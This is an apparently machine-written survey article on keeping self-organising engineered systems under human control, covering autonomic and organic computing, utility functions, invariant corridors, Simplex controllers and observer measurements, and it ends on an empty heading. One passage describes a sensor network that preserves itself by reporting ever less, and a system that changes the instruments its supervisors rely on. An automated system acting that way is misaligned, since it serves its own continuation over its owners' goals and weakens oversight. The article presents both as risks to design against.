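# Keeping Self-Organising Engineered Systems Tied to Human Goals: Monitoring, Steering and Negotiated Control

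## Self-organising engineered systems and why they must answer to people

Self-organising engineered systems are machines, programs and networks that rearrange themselves while they run. Engineers have built or proposed them for traffic signals, data centres, communication networks, teams of robots and swarms of small spacecraft. Because designers leave part of such a system's arrangement open, it can cope with conditions that nobody foresaw, but they also cannot fully predict what it will do. Since the early 2000s, two research programmes in particular, IBM's autonomic computing and the German organic computing initiative, have tried to let technical systems rearrange themselves while still serving the people who own and use them.

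### Self-organisation, self-adaptation and emergence

A self-organising system changes its own structure, meaning its parts and the links between them, while it is running and without an explicit command from outside. De Wolf and Holvoet (2005), in *Emergence Versus Self-Organisation*, give the example of an ad hoc network, in which devices detect one another and set up the connections themselves. The system may still receive information from outside, as long as it is not an instruction. On their account, a computer self-organises if it configures the necessary software itself when someone plugs in a new device, but not if the user has to install the software. Whether a system counts as self-organising therefore depends on where one draws its boundary, and in particular on whether that boundary includes its human supervisors.

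Self-adaptation is a change in a system's settings or behaviour in response to conditions. Some music and video services adjust how they compress a stream as network capacity changes, to keep the quality as high as the connection permits. Only a setting changes, while the system's parts and their links stay the same. Huebscher and McCann (2008), in *A survey of Autonomic Computing*, count these services among the early examples. Tomforde, Sick and Müller-Schloer (2017), in *Organic Computing in the Spotlight*, also distinguish changes to parameters from changes to structure, though many writers use "self-adaptation" and "self-organisation" interchangeably.

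Emergent behaviour is an orderly pattern in a whole system that arises from interactions among its parts and that nobody explicitly programmed. *Self-Organisation and Emergence in MAS* (Di Marzo Serugendo, Gleizes and Karageorgos, 2006) describes robots that carry boxes from one room to another through two corridors where they cannot pass each other. Nobody assigns a direction to either corridor, and each robot perceives only what is near it. When the robots follow cooperative rules, the corridors still become one-way.

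Emergence and self-organisation often occur together, but either can occur alone. A group of programs organises itself without emergence when it elects a leader that directs the rest by an explicit plan. The volume of a gas emerges from the attraction and repulsion of its particles, but the gas does not organise itself. The difference matters for human control because a person can in principle read and change a leader's plan, whereas a system whose behaviour emerges from its parts may have no plan to read. De Wolf and Holvoet conclude that in an emergent system one can control the actions of the parts but not directly control the whole.

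### Why decisions moved from design time to run time

Engineers traditionally decide how a system will behave at design time, before it goes into service. By 2001 IBM had concluded that this was becoming unworkable for large computer systems. Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, set out the company's reasons. Some installations ran to tens of millions of lines of code. A single database product might have hundreds of adjustable parameters, which few people knew how to set, and tuning one large subsystem could have unexpected effects on all the others. Merging two systems could take a team of expert programmers months. As more systems became connected, their architects were less able to anticipate how the components would interact, so they left those questions to run time, when the system is operating. Huebscher and McCann compare the situation to the telephone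 service of the 1920s, when demand grew so fast that people feared a shortage of trained switchboard operators, until automatic exchanges removed the need for them.

Communication delays, as well as a shortage of skilled staff, are a reason to build systems that organise themselves. Mission control cannot steer a deep-space probe through a sudden emergency because signals take too long to travel to the probe and back. NASA's Autonomous NanoTechnology Swarm, a project that began in 2005, was a plan to send 1,000 small craft into the asteroid belt. An expected 60 to 70 per cent would be lost on entry, and the survivors would form working groups under a coordinating craft. Engineers could not have assigned those groups beforehand because they could not know which craft would survive.

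Tomforde and colleagues summarise the idea in the motto "Move design-time decisions into runtime!" They say that an organic system returns to an acceptable level of performance sooner after a disturbance than a conventional one, although it is not generally faster and its decisions are not generally better. They call this faster recovery robustness, and they regard self-organisation and self-adaptation as means to it rather than ends in themselves.

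### The monitor, analyse, plan, execute loop

A self-adaptive system usually has two parts. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) describes them as a managed system, which does the work that its users want done, and a managing system, which adjusts how the managed system does it. The managing system runs a feedback loop called MAPE-K, which IBM proposed as a reference model. The name comes from the loop's four steps (monitor, analyse, plan, execute) and the knowledge they share.

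In a group of web servers, for example, sensors record how long the servers take to answer requests and how heavily they use processor, memory, disk and network. In the monitoring step, the managing program collects these readings and organises them into situations that need analysis (IBM, *Autonomic Computing*, 2004). The analysis step determines whether the situation calls for a change. Huebscher and McCann give a sample rule: if 95 per cent of response times exceed two seconds and spare resources are available, increase the number of active servers. In the planning step, the program works out the actions needed to do this, and in the execution step it carries them out through effectors, the interfaces that let it alter the servers. Every step draws on the shared knowledge, which often includes a model of how the system's components fit together. Monitoring then begins again, and the new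 readings show whether the extra servers have helped.

Starting another server changes the system's parts, so a loop of this kind can produce self-organisation as well as self-adaptation. Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues would call it weak self-organisation, because a central planner inside the system does the rearranging. Strong self-organisation has no central control, either inside or outside the system. A person who wants to redirect the web servers can go to the managing program and its rules, but it is much less clear where to correct a strongly self-organising system.

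An operator who carries out some of the loop's steps, for instance by approving each plan, is "in the loop". An operator who watches the system and acts only when necessary is "on the loop". The two research programmes differed mainly on how far people should withdraw from being in the loop, and whether they should remain on it.

### Autonomic computing and organic computing

The name "autonomic computing" comes from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention. Paul Horn, then IBM's head of research, introduced the idea in a speech in March 2001, and the company published its manifesto that October. DARPA, the American military research agency, had already begun related work, in 1997 on soldiers' radios that found their own routes for messages across a battlefield, and in 2000 on software that used built-in probes and gauges to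 adjust itself. IBM's contribution was to make self-management a general aim for commercial computing, with people setting high-level objectives and the system handling the details.

Kephart and Chess expected people to hand over system management in stages. Automated functions would at first only gather information for human administrators, then suggest courses of action, and eventually, as trust grew, make lower-level decisions and act on them. People would make fewer decisions, mostly higher-level ones, but they would still supply the policies. Kephart and Chess warned that although a self-managing system reduces the number of human errors, it magnifies the consequences of any error in its goals. Such an error is also very hard to trace, because a policy affects behaviour only indirectly.

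Organic computing took shape in Germany at almost the same time. Computer engineers met in November 2002 to predict the main technical developments of the next five to ten years, and about twenty of them, from universities and industry, then wrote a position paper under that title. The German Research Foundation funded a priority programme from 2005 to 2011. The researchers focused mainly on large collections of small devices, each with sensors and actuators, that people would encounter in cars, factories, offices and homes, and less on data centres.

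Schmeck (2008), one of the programme's leading figures, wrote in *Organic Computing* that IBM's autonomic computing removes human users from the control loop, whereas organic computing emphasises interaction with them and requires "controlled self-organisation". Schmeck granted that the phrase sounds like a contradiction, since engineers had traditionally thought of a system as either self-organised or controlled. The contrast with IBM is perhaps a little overdrawn, because Kephart and Chess left people in charge of the policies. Organic computing added a standing right to intervene after the policies were in place. The system organises itself while the results are acceptable. When they are not, a person intervenes, or a supervising unit called an observer/controller does so according to that person's goals. Most of the contradiction disappears if control is occasional in this way.

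A self-organising system should therefore have some autonomy, but not full autonomy. With zero autonomy, the user has to make every decision, which brings back the complexity that engineers wanted to escape. With full autonomy, nobody can correct the system. Schmeck built a numerical scale that compares the choices open inside a system with those left to its user, and marked the top of the scale, where the user has none, as undesirable. Nine years later, Tomforde and colleagues still wanted systems to take local decisions without becoming systems that "cannot [be] controlled by the human user any longer".

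Würtz, Bellman and colleagues (2010), however, argued in their editorial *Special Issue on Organic Computing* that systems of this scale and complexity cannot be monitored and controlled entirely from outside, and must do much of this themselves. They described the methods as still in their infancy, and every paper in their issue relied on computer simulation. IBM-style self-adaptation is further along in practice. Mahdavi Hezavehi cites a large 2023 survey which found that companies widely apply the principle of adapting software by reference to a model of its own architecture. This is good evidence that the loop is useful in practice, but it is not evidence that people can keep control of a system that also reorganises itself without a central planner.

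### The tether

Bellman, Landauer and Nelson (2008) state the demand for human control most strongly, in *Systems Engineering for Organic Computing*. They write that an organic system must "always remain tethered to us", meaning that people must be able to monitor it and shape it to their own purposes for as long as it operates. They also want engineers to borrow more from biology than most had dared to, so the demand does not come from distrust of self-organisation. One thing they would borrow is what they call permissiveness, the tendency of living things to let any variation or interaction stand unless it proves harmful. But they argue that biology cannot supply everything an engineered system needs, and they give two differences between organisms and machines to show why.

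First, an engineered system is "alien" to its surroundings. An organism grows out of the same materials as its environment and continually rebuilds itself from them. It also competes and cooperates with other organisms in an ecosystem, where only structures that were viable have persisted. An engineered system is usually made of materials quite unlike those around it, and its job may have little to do with anything else in the place where it works. Evolution has not fitted it to that place, so its designers must give it detailed models of its operating environment and sensors that pick up the features that matter.

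The second difference is that people deploy an engineered system to achieve something other than its own survival. An organism succeeds in evolutionary terms if it survives and reproduces, but a technical system can keep itself in excellent condition and still be useless. Bellman and colleagues warn that immediate disadvantages to the system may bias its decisions against its owners' long-term goals. A network of battery-powered sensors could extend its life by reporting less and less often, until it provided no information at all. Developers must also consider legal, political, social and moral matters that lie outside the system's operating context.

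The second of these differences is the stronger reason for tying such systems to people. Taken alone, the first, the alien character of a machine, is a reason for better sensors and models, and a sufficiently well-equipped system might make up the deficit without human help. But if the purpose of a system lies with its users, its success in keeping itself going does not show that it is serving them, and somebody who knows what they want has to be able to check. This would hold even if every system so far had behaved well, because the argument is about what such systems are for.

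### What this changes for the engineer

In conventional systems engineering, as Bellman and colleagues describe it, engineers assign each function to a particular component and fix the interfaces between components early in the design. Later work builds on those choices, and engineers tend to stop considering the alternatives. They also disregard the many small interactions that the block diagram does not show, because they expect these not to affect the whole system. That expectation was already becoming less reliable in 2008, when an advanced microprocessor had more than 700 million transistors in less than half a square centimetre. It fails altogether in a system that reorganises itself, because those same interactions can produce new behaviour.

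The engineer therefore stops trying to determine every property and instead builds in ways for people to evaluate, guide, discourage or prevent the system's behaviour. Schmeck's running example is a set of traffic signals. Traditionally, an engineer would work out the timings and install them. If the signals choose their own timings, the engineer might provide readings of queues and delays that people can check, a goal such as shorter waits, a limit on the length of green phases, and a way to restore the fixed timetable.

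Success also has to be judged differently. Behaviour that emerges during operation falls outside the specification, so engineers can no longer judge whether it is acceptable by checking that it conforms. Bellman and colleagues conclude that engineers must stop seeking an optimum defined in advance and accept reasonable solutions that the system produces as it runs, judged by criteria that develop along with it. They also expect the relationship between people and the system to become less one-sided. A self-organising system is partly its own developer, and they argue that people should deal with it largely by negotiation and much less by fixed control.

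Engineers have to choose the points of intervention before anyone knows where people will need them. Bellman and colleagues partly address this problem by calling for instruments that change as the system changes. They also want the system to retain some of the means of working out what its activity is for, since its designers are unlikely to be available for its whole working life.

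## Stating the goals and limits the system must keep

A self-organising system can serve human purposes only if someone first puts those purposes into a form it can use. A city may want its traffic to flow well, but a signal controller can act only on quantities it can calculate, such as average delay per vehicle. Gerasimou, Vogel and Diaconescu (2019) note in *Software Engineering for Intelligent and Autonomous Systems (SEfIAS)*, a report on a research seminar, that this translation takes a lot of human work and loses information that would have helped the system do better.

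Engineers write down both goals, which the system should achieve as far as it can, and limits, which are conditions it must keep. The system may achieve one goal less fully to achieve another better, but it may not break a limit to achieve any goal.

### Action rules, goals and utility functions

In 2004, IBM researchers Jeffrey Kephart and William Walsh distinguished three types of policies, the instructions people give to a self-managing system. An action policy prescribes an exact response to a particular situation. A goal policy sets the performance the system must reach and lets the system choose its actions. A utility function assigns a number to every possible state of the system, and the system seeks the state with the highest number.

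At a road junction, an action policy might extend the northern green phase by five seconds whenever more than ten cars are waiting there. A goal policy might require the average delay to stay below 40 seconds. A utility function might subtract one point for every second of average delay and twenty points for every stop the average vehicle makes.

Walsh, Tesauro and colleagues point out in *Utility Functions in Autonomic Systems* that writing an action policy requires detailed, low-level knowledge of the system, which IBM hoped administrators would no longer need. Whoever writes the junction rule must know that five seconds is the right extension, and the rule doesn't help in situations that nobody listed.

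The writer of a goal policy needs to know only what performance is good enough. But a simple goal just divides states into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It gives the system no basis for improving once the goal is met, or for preferring a small shortfall to a large one. Some researchers have therefore softened their goals, for instance by having the system minimise the shortfall.

A utility function requires the most from its writer, who has to say how much better one state is than another. In the junction example, this means deciding that one stop is as bad as twenty seconds of waiting. If the system also has a model that predicts the effects of its settings and a method for searching among them, it can find the best available state even in conditions that nobody foresaw. Walsh and colleagues concede that people will often find it difficult to express their utility for the parts of a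 large system. Kephart (2011), in *The Utility of Utility*, recommends service contracts as one source of numbers.

Walsh and colleagues tested the idea on a small data centre with three servers and two applications. One application simulated a share-trading site, which earned nearly 1,000 points when it answered quickly and almost nothing when its response time rose well above 30 milliseconds. The other was a long-running batch job, which earned more with each extra server but far less than the trading site at its best. Nobody had to say what a server was worth to the trading site, because its managing program worked that out from the value of a fast response:

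Û(R) = max over C of U(S(C, R, D′), D′)

Here R is the number of servers, C stands for the settings the program can adjust, D′ is the forecast demand, S is the service level the model predicts, and U is the utility people assigned to that service level. A second program, the arbiter, collected these values from both applications and chose the division of servers with the highest total.

As demand on the trading site rose, the arbiter gave it more servers. When demand rose so far that even three servers could not produce a useful response time, the arbiter moved them all to the batch job, then returned them when demand fell. This was correct under the utility function, since the servers were adding no utility at the trading site. An owner who wanted customers always to get some answer, however slow, would have objected, but nobody had included that goal in the function. Later in the same run,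 the researchers moved the steep part of the trading site's utility curve from 30 to 40 milliseconds. The site could then achieve high utility with fewer servers, and the system adjusted without anyone rewriting how it allocated them.

### Target, acceptance and survival

Schmeck describes goals in terms of the states a system can be in. A state is a full list of values that describe the system and its surroundings at one moment. For a junction, it includes the cars the detectors have registered, their speeds and arrival times, and the current signal settings. The user supplies evaluation criteria, η, which turn each state into one or more numbers. If the criteria are average delay and number of stops, each state of the junction becomes a point on a chart with delay on one axis and stops on the other. The user also supplies thresholds, θ, for how much delay and how many stops are tolerable.

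The target space contains the states in which all the criteria equal zero, which would mean that no vehicle waits or stops. A busy junction will never achieve this, so a user might instead measure the excess over some ambitious value. The acceptance space contains every state within the thresholds, for example those with an average delay of at most 40 seconds and at most one stop per vehicle. The survival space is larger still and contains the states from which control actions can bring the system back into the acceptance space. A long queue after a football match is in the survival space if longer green phases can clear it.

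Schmeck calls everything beyond the survival space a dead zone. A junction whose signals have lost power is in the dead zone if the only control actions available are changes to signal timing, but not if sending a repair crew also counts as one. The engineer therefore has to specify which actions count in order to define the boundary.

These spaces allow exact definitions of several words that engineers otherwise use loosely. Each definition refers to a particular set of disturbances, D.

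- **Robust:** the system is weakly robust if no disturbance in D takes it out of the acceptance space. If roadworks raise the junction's delay from 25 to 35 seconds, it is still acceptable. Strong robustness also requires that a system in the target space stay there.
- **Adaptable:** a disturbance may push the system out of the acceptance space, but only into the survival space, and outside control can bring it back. The delay rises to 70 seconds, and a traffic engineer loads a new timetable that reduces it.
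- **Adaptive:** the system is adaptable and also returns without outside control. The signals find the new timetable themselves.
- **Flexible:** the system copes with a change in the goals while conditions stay the same. Suppose the city decides to reduce exhaust fumes and lowers the threshold from one stop per vehicle to 0.6. The junction may now be outside the acceptance space although no driver has done anything differently, and it is flexible if it can reach the new one.

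Flexibility is defined the same way whether people impose the new thresholds or negotiate them with the system. Schmeck classed an experimental traffic-signal controller as robust, adaptive and flexible, but such labels are not very informative without the list of disturbances. For example, a junction can be robust against roadworks but fail completely when a detector breaks. Schmeck also left open whether "control by objectives" works at all, and listed it as a research challenge.

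Gerasimou and colleagues observe that fixed thresholds can rule out configurations that people would have accepted, and that users expect a robot or a car to keep working even when it cannot meet a minimum threshold. One remedy is RELAX, a requirements language that lets developers specify where a requirement is uncertain or may be relaxed.

### How a stated goal goes wrong

Kephart documents an engineering case in which specialists wrote a precise goal that did not express what administrators wanted. Cooling can account for about half of a data centre's energy consumption, largely because operators overcool. Kephart's group wanted to save energy while keeping the whole room below a maximum temperature, so they multiplied two terms:

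U(E, T) = U_E(E) × U_T(T)

The first term is the monetary value of the energy saved. The second is 1 if the temperature is below the maximum everywhere and 0 otherwise, so overheating cancels any saving.

Nobody can measure the temperature at every point in a room, so the group had to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. They chose the readings of a finite set of sensors, which means a hot spot between two sensors would not affect the score.

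The group then compared two cases in a room with ten sensors, one where all ten were too hot and one where only one was. The function scored both cases zero, although most administrators would much prefer a single hot sensor. So if no fan speed could cool that one sensor enough, every fan speed would score zero, and the function would not favour speeds that protected the equipment near the other nine.

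Kephart replaced the abrupt step for each sensor with a smooth curve, 1/(1 + e^(−α(Tmax − Ti))), where Ti is the sensor's temperature and α sets the steepness. With α at 2, a single sensor one degree above Tmax multiplies the score by about 0.12, and ten such sensors together multiply it by less than a billionth.

The function also lacked a lower bound on temperature, although ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, specifies a minimum as well as a maximum. Another version of the curve therefore fell at both low and high temperatures.

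The weights were harder to correct. Kephart considered adding the cost of energy to the cost of wearing out equipment sooner, which required an estimate of how much heat shortens a machine's life. Published estimates differed widely. Seagate's implied that a disk drive would last a quarter as long if it ran 35°C hotter, whereas Google had reported little deterioration below 40°C. Small changes in such numbers can greatly change the system's behaviour. In the original version, raising the maximum permitted temperature from below 76°F to above 84°F changed the best setting to one with one of the two cooling units switched off.

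No equipment overheated. The group found the faults by checking the function against simple examples, and Kephart reports energy savings of 10 to 12 per cent. The case is still a warning, because nobody had written down that one hot sensor is better than ten, though any administrator could have said so at once.

Smoothing the curve also had the side effect of letting the controller trade the temperature maximum against energy use, so a large enough energy saving can now outweigh a slightly overheated sensor. An administrator may want this for a room full of servers. But if the system must never trade a condition away, engineers have to state that condition separately from the utility function.

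### Limits in a robot cell that repairs itself

SAVE ORCA, a project at the University of Augsburg within the German organic computing programme, developed the restore-invariant approach to stating such limits. The engineer writes a logical formula, the invariant, that is true in every state in which the system can do its job. Nafz, Seebach and colleagues (2011) describe these states as a corridor in *Constraining Self-organisation Through Corridors of Correct Behaviour*. Whenever the formula becomes false, the system has left the corridor and must reorganise itself until the formula is true again. The engineer specifies only the conditions that a configuration must meet, and the system can choose any configuration that meets them.

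*Formal Modeling and Verification of Systems with Self-x Properties* (Güdemann, Ortmeier and Reif, 2006) details the project's main example, a production cell with three robots and two carts. The robots make a hole in each workpiece, insert a screw and then tighten it with a screwdriver. Each robot has the tools for all three jobs, but changing tools takes time, so each normally keeps to one job while the carts carry workpieces between robots. The invariant is that the cell's current configuration allows it to process a workpiece in the right order.

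Suppose the drilling robot's drill breaks. Nafz, Güdemann and colleagues (2006), in *Applications in Organic Computing*, point out that a conventional cell would stop and wait for maintenance. In the self-organising cell, the control program detects that a robot has a job its tool can no longer do. The invariant is now false, so the robots and carts interrupt their work.

Once they have all stopped, the control program gives each robot a job and each cart a route. The robot with the broken drill takes over tightening, the robot that was tightening takes over drilling, and the middle robot keeps inserting screws. The carts' routes have to change too, because the workpieces would otherwise reach the tools in the wrong order. Unfinished workpieces go back to the start, but the cell records the work already done on them, so a robot lets a workpiece pass rather than repeat a step. The invariant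 is true again and production resumes.

The cell can do this only because it has spare tools, and each breakage leaves it with fewer. If all three drills break, no assignment of jobs will work. Before then, engineers might accept slower production in which one robot does two jobs, but they would have to write a weaker invariant to permit it, because the formula in Güdemann and colleagues' model requires exactly one robot for each job.

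In larger systems the invariant combines many conditions. Nafz and colleagues give two examples for a factory or a logistics network. First, an agent (a machine or vehicle that can take on a role) may have only roles that use its working capabilities. Second, if an agent's role is to hand something to another agent, the second agent must have a role that accepts it. Each agent can check the first condition for itself, so the system can monitor it without a central controller.

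### What the proofs guarantee

Güdemann and colleagues analysed the robot cell with a model checker, a program that examines all the possible behaviours of a finite model. They proved that every workpiece eventually receives all three treatments as long as a correct assignment of jobs remains possible, and that no workpiece ever receives them in the wrong order. They also proved basic facts about the model, for example that two workpieces never occupy the same robot.

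These results assume that every finished configuration covers all three jobs and gives the carts different routes. They also assume that, immediately after a reorganisation, no robot has a job for which its tool is broken, provided that a correct assignment exists. Güdemann and colleagues proved that the cell will work correctly if something reliably restores the invariant, but they did not program a method for finding correct assignments. Their model includes broken tools but not, for example, a cart that breaks down. "Eventually" also sets no deadline, so an extremely slow cell would satisfy the theorem.

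Nafz and colleagues' 2011 chapter separates the proof about the working system from the proof about its reorganisation. It specifies reorganisation by a formula in temporal logic, a logic for statements about what happens over time:

□(¬INV → ◇(INV ∨ Θ))

In words, whenever the invariant INV is false, eventually either INV is true again or Θ holds. Θ is the condition under which the system may give up, which in Schmeck's terms marks the edge of the survival space. The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on how the engineer defines Θ. If Θ can never hold, reorganisation must always succeed, which is impossible for a system with a finite supply of spare parts. If Θ holds whenever the search program reports that it has found no solution, a program that always gives up satisfies the formula. Engineers usually choose something in between, such as a condition on how much redundancy remains.

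The search programs are difficult to verify. Many use learning or imitate biological evolution, and they do not always return valid answers. Nafz and colleagues therefore place a short program, the result checker, between the search and the working system. It blocks any proposed configuration that violates the invariant, so engineers need to verify only the checker.

This solution saves effort, but a checker can only reject bad configurations, so production resumes only if the search finds an acceptable one. If the engineers forgot a danger when they wrote the invariant, a configuration with that danger will also pass. In a later chapter, Nafz, Steghöfer and colleagues make some of the assumptions explicit as "relies", which an engineer can examine one by one.

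### A trusted controller in reserve

The restore-invariant approach repairs the system after it leaves the corridor. This works in manufacturing, where workpieces can wait during the repair, but not in an aircraft. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a design called Simplex for machines that must not break their limits even briefly.

A Simplex system has two controllers. The complex one performs better and normally runs the machine, but may be unverified. The other is simple enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly. A decision module repeatedly checks whether the machine is still in the region of states from which the simple controller could keep it within its limits. If the machine is about to leave that region, the module hands control to the simple controller. For a delivery robot whose simple controller can only brake, the module must switch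 while the robot still has room to stop before an obstacle. The region resembles Schmeck's survival space, except that engineers calculate it for one controller and the machine must stay within its limits while it recovers.

The machine then stays within its limits whatever the complex controller does, provided that the engineers' model of the machine and its surroundings is accurate, the sensors work, the simple controller and the decision module are correct, and the checks are frequent enough. However, the machine performs less well whenever the simple controller is in charge.

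For a set of traffic signals, the old fixed timetable is an obvious simple controller. Finding one is harder for a system without central control, and harder still if the system changes its own structure, because the engineers analysed the simple controller on the old structure.

### The conditions a design covers

Every guarantee of this kind holds only under the conditions the engineers considered. For automated vehicles, these conditions are called the operational design domain, which typically covers road types, speed ranges and the state of the surroundings. A vehicle should detect when it is leaving its domain and reach a safe state.

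*From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (Weyns and Andersson, 2023) extends the idea of an operational design domain to computing systems in general. It defines the domain as a set of working points (u, c), where u is the utility the system provides in context c. A point belongs to the set if it meets the requirements and constraints and falls within the range of contexts the system was designed for.

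Their example is a network of battery-powered sensors that can deliver 30 packets of data per second when radio interference is slight and 10 in the worst interference the design allows for. The radios have three power settings. The lowest makes the batteries last five to eight years but works only in easy conditions, while the highest copes with the worst conditions but drains the batteries in one to three years. A managing program can switch between the settings as demand and interference change, which is adaptation within the domain. If the users want 40 packets per second, none of the settings will provide it. Somebody has to extend the design, perhaps by adding radio settings, and the new domain is the old one plus the extension.

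People do most of this work today, but Weyns and Andersson propose that systems should eventually do it themselves. A system that met conditions outside its domain would go to a safe state, then look for components to extend itself, using data sheets that describe where each component works. They call the proposal exploratory and partly speculative.

They also acknowledge that engineers can rarely define a real system's domain completely. Testing provides assurance only for the parts that somebody has tested, and the domain of a component that learns is especially hard to determine. This is a serious problem for a system that extends itself, because the earlier proofs do not cover the extension. Someone would have to verify each extension before the system used it, or accept that the guarantees do not apply to it.

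### Forbidding and permitting

The result checker follows a common engineering rule of forbidding anything that nobody has checked. *Applications in Organic Computing* describes another example, from a different project in the German programme, which involves the networked computers in a car. When someone wants to install a new program, the car first analyses whether all the programs, old and new, would still meet their deadlines. If they would not, it looks for a different way to distribute the work. If it finds none, it refuses the update.

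Bellman and colleagues would borrow the opposite rule from biology, a permissiveness principle that allows anything that has not proved harmful. They argue that living things do not directly control many, perhaps most, of their internal interactions, and that they can draw on the resulting variety to adapt to the unexpected. If engineers allow only what the specification covers, they exclude emergent behaviour and lose much of what they hoped to gain from self-organisation.

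Prohibitions rule out some useful behaviour, and engineers must also write the conditions and build models to check them. Gerasimou and colleagues describe the same trade-off in choosing controllers, where components that engineers have tested beforehand offer more guarantees but cope less well with unforeseen situations.

The drawback of permitting is that harm may have to occur before anyone prohibits its cause. Bellman and colleagues accept that the principle works only where the effects of variations can be discovered and there is a population of elements to vary. Most mutations are harmful or lethal, but a species survives them because other members do not carry them. NASA's planned swarm of 1,000 spacecraft might have tolerated failed experiments by a few of its members. A city has only one road network, and its drivers have not agreed to be experimented on. Bellman and colleagues also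 note that some unintended interactions do damage only over a long time, and these could spread widely before anyone had grounds to forbid them.

An engineer can fix some conditions strictly and leave the rest of the system free to adapt. The corridor in the restore-invariant approach permits any configuration inside it and forbids only those outside, so the engineer must decide which conditions to put in the invariant. Conditions whose violation would be irreversible belong in the invariant, even if including them makes the system somewhat less adaptable. Gerasimou and colleagues similarly recommend guaranteeing behaviour in safety-critical situations and allowing controllers to explore elsewhere, even if the controllers temporarily breach their performance guarantees. How much an engineer can safely leave to exploration depends on how quickly the available measurements reveal harm.

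## Measuring what the system is doing

People can forbid a harmful behaviour only after they have noticed it, and in a self-organising system they often cannot predict what to look for. Bellman and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Langton's ant, a program that moves an "ant" across a grid of white squares. The ant turns right on a white square and left on a black one, and each square changes colour as the ant leaves it. The trail is symmetrical at first and then looks chaotic, but after about ten thousand steps the ant begins to build a straight "highway" that continues forever. Nobody can deduce this from the two rules without running the program. A swarm of robots is much more complicated, so engineers have to measure it while it runs.

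### How much to measure, and of what kind

Instrumentation is the set of sensors, probes and records that let people, or the system itself, know the system's state. Bellman and colleagues ask how much instrumentation, and what kind, is good enough.

Measuring everything in a system can change how the system behaves, because instruments use some of the same resources. A program that times every request on a busy server takes processor time away from those requests. Bellman and colleagues point out that in a wireless network of moving devices, the messages that track the devices' locations can leave no capacity for the messages people want to send. If every device sent its location to every other device, ten devices would exchange 90 messages per round, and 1,000 devices would exchange 999,000.

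Even if measurements were free and harmless, someone would still have to interpret them. Data on every part are useful only with a model as detailed as the data, and a more detailed model needs more information before its results are certain enough to use. An engineer with readings from every molecule in a stream of water could not tell from those readings alone that the flow was becoming turbulent. But engineers cannot ignore the detail, because small interactions sometimes combine into the dominant effect.

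Bellman and colleagues would therefore place almost all instruments at the higher levels of a system. They consider high-level descriptions almost always adequate. Physicists describe a gas by its pressure and temperature without following its molecules, and a traffic engineer can describe a junction by its queues and average delay. The exceptions are hard to spot, because an average can stay the same while the individual values change. The average delay for 100 drivers is 30 seconds whether they all wait 30 seconds or 90 wait 20 seconds and ten wait two minutes.

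To catch such cases, they want the system to revise its own instruments. Its models would take in measurements continuously, rank the sources of uncertainty and propose new measurements to reduce them. A junction controller that could not explain a growing queue might start recording traffic on each approach road separately. A US National Science Foundation programme had already considered simulations that direct when and where to collect the next data. The instruments would also have to change when the system's structure changes. When robots form a new working group, the system needs readings for that group, and it can arrange them only if its description of itself is up to date.

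In 2008 this was a research proposal, and the models it requires did not yet exist. It is also risky because a system that revises its own instruments changes what its supervisors can see. Measurements used to check a limit should probably stay outside the system's control.

### From raw readings to a description of the situation

In organic computing, the observer measures what the system is doing. *Controlled Self-Organisation Using Learning Classifier Systems* (Richter, 2009) describes the stages of this measurement in detail. They are easiest to follow in an example, such as eight robots that carry goods around a warehouse with four zones.

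A monitor samples the robots' positions at a set rate and saves them in a log. A pre-processor selects the relevant data and calculates further quantities, such as each robot's speed from two successive positions. A data analyser reduces these values to a few that describe the whole group, such as how tightly the robots are clustered. A predictor uses the log to estimate what will happen next, perhaps by extending each robot's path in a straight line. An aggregator smooths out noise and combines the results into a short list of figures for the controller, which decides whether to intervene.

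Prediction gives the controller more time if the forecasts are good. Richter's minimum standard is that a predictor should do better than two trivial forecasts, one that the next value will equal the last and one that it will change by the same amount as last time.

Another component, the model of observation, determines which attributes the observer measures and which methods it uses to analyse and predict them. It can also change how detailed the measurements are, how much of the system they cover and how often the monitor takes them. If the robots begin to crowd into one zone, the controller can make the monitor take readings there more often. This is a modest version of the self-revising instruments that Bellman and colleagues want, since the observer can choose only among the sensors and methods it already has.

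### Measuring order with entropy

A person watching a self-organising system can often see intuitively that a pattern has emerged. In *Quantitative Emergence*, Mnif and Müller-Schloer (2006) wanted to automate this judgement. They defined emergence as an increase in order and measured order by entropy, a quantity from Claude Shannon's information theory. Their measure became one of the tools in Richter's data analyser.

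The observer first chooses an attribute, such as the zone a robot is in, and counts how many robots have each value. Dividing by the total number of robots gives the proportions p₁, p₂ and so on. The entropy is then

H = Σ pⱼ × log₂(1/pⱼ)

and its unit is the bit. Entropy is highest when the robots are spread evenly over the zones, and zero when they are all in the same one. It can be understood as the amount of information needed to say which zone a robot is in. Emergence, E, is the fall in entropy during the process:

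E = H_start − H_end

Suppose the eight robots begin with two in each of the four zones. Every proportion is 1/4, so

H_start = 4 × (1/4 × log₂ 4) = 2 bits

Later, seven robots are in one zone and one is in another. The empty zones contribute nothing, so

H_end = 7/8 × log₂(8/7) + 1/8 × log₂ 8 ≈ 0.169 + 0.375 ≈ 0.54 bits

Order has therefore risen by about 1.46 bits. A running system may have no obvious starting point, so Richter compares the current entropy with the maximum possible, which here is also 2 bits. Dividing the difference by the maximum gives a relative value between 0 and 1, here about 0.73.

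The subtraction makes sense only if both readings use the same level of description. Imagine that the observer had originally divided the warehouse into eight small zones with one robot in each, which gives an entropy of 3 bits. If it then merged the small zones in pairs, the entropy would drop to 2 bits although no robot had moved. The observer has to subtract the part of the fall that comes from the change of view:

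E = H_start − H_end − ΔH_view

If the robots now crowd together as before, the total fall is 3 − 0.54 = 2.46 bits. The change of view accounts for 1 bit of this, so E is again 1.46 bits. Subtracting that 1 bit is equivalent to recalculating the first reading with the new zones.

The result also depends on the attribute being measured. Richter gives the example of nine balls, four red and five green. The balls are neatly arranged, but the entropy of their colours is 0.99 bits, almost the maximum of 1. With eight balls of one colour and one of the other, it would be 0.50. The observer therefore calculates a separate value for each attribute, and Richter calls the full list the system's fingerprint.

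Some order appears by chance. If the eight robots wander independently and are equally likely to be in any zone, their entropy averages about 1.68 bits, because they seldom divide exactly two to a zone. In about one of every 655 independent readings, at least seven of them will be in the same zone by chance. An observer that treated every such reading as a problem would raise some false alarms, and more of them the more often it took readings.

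### Order that nobody wanted

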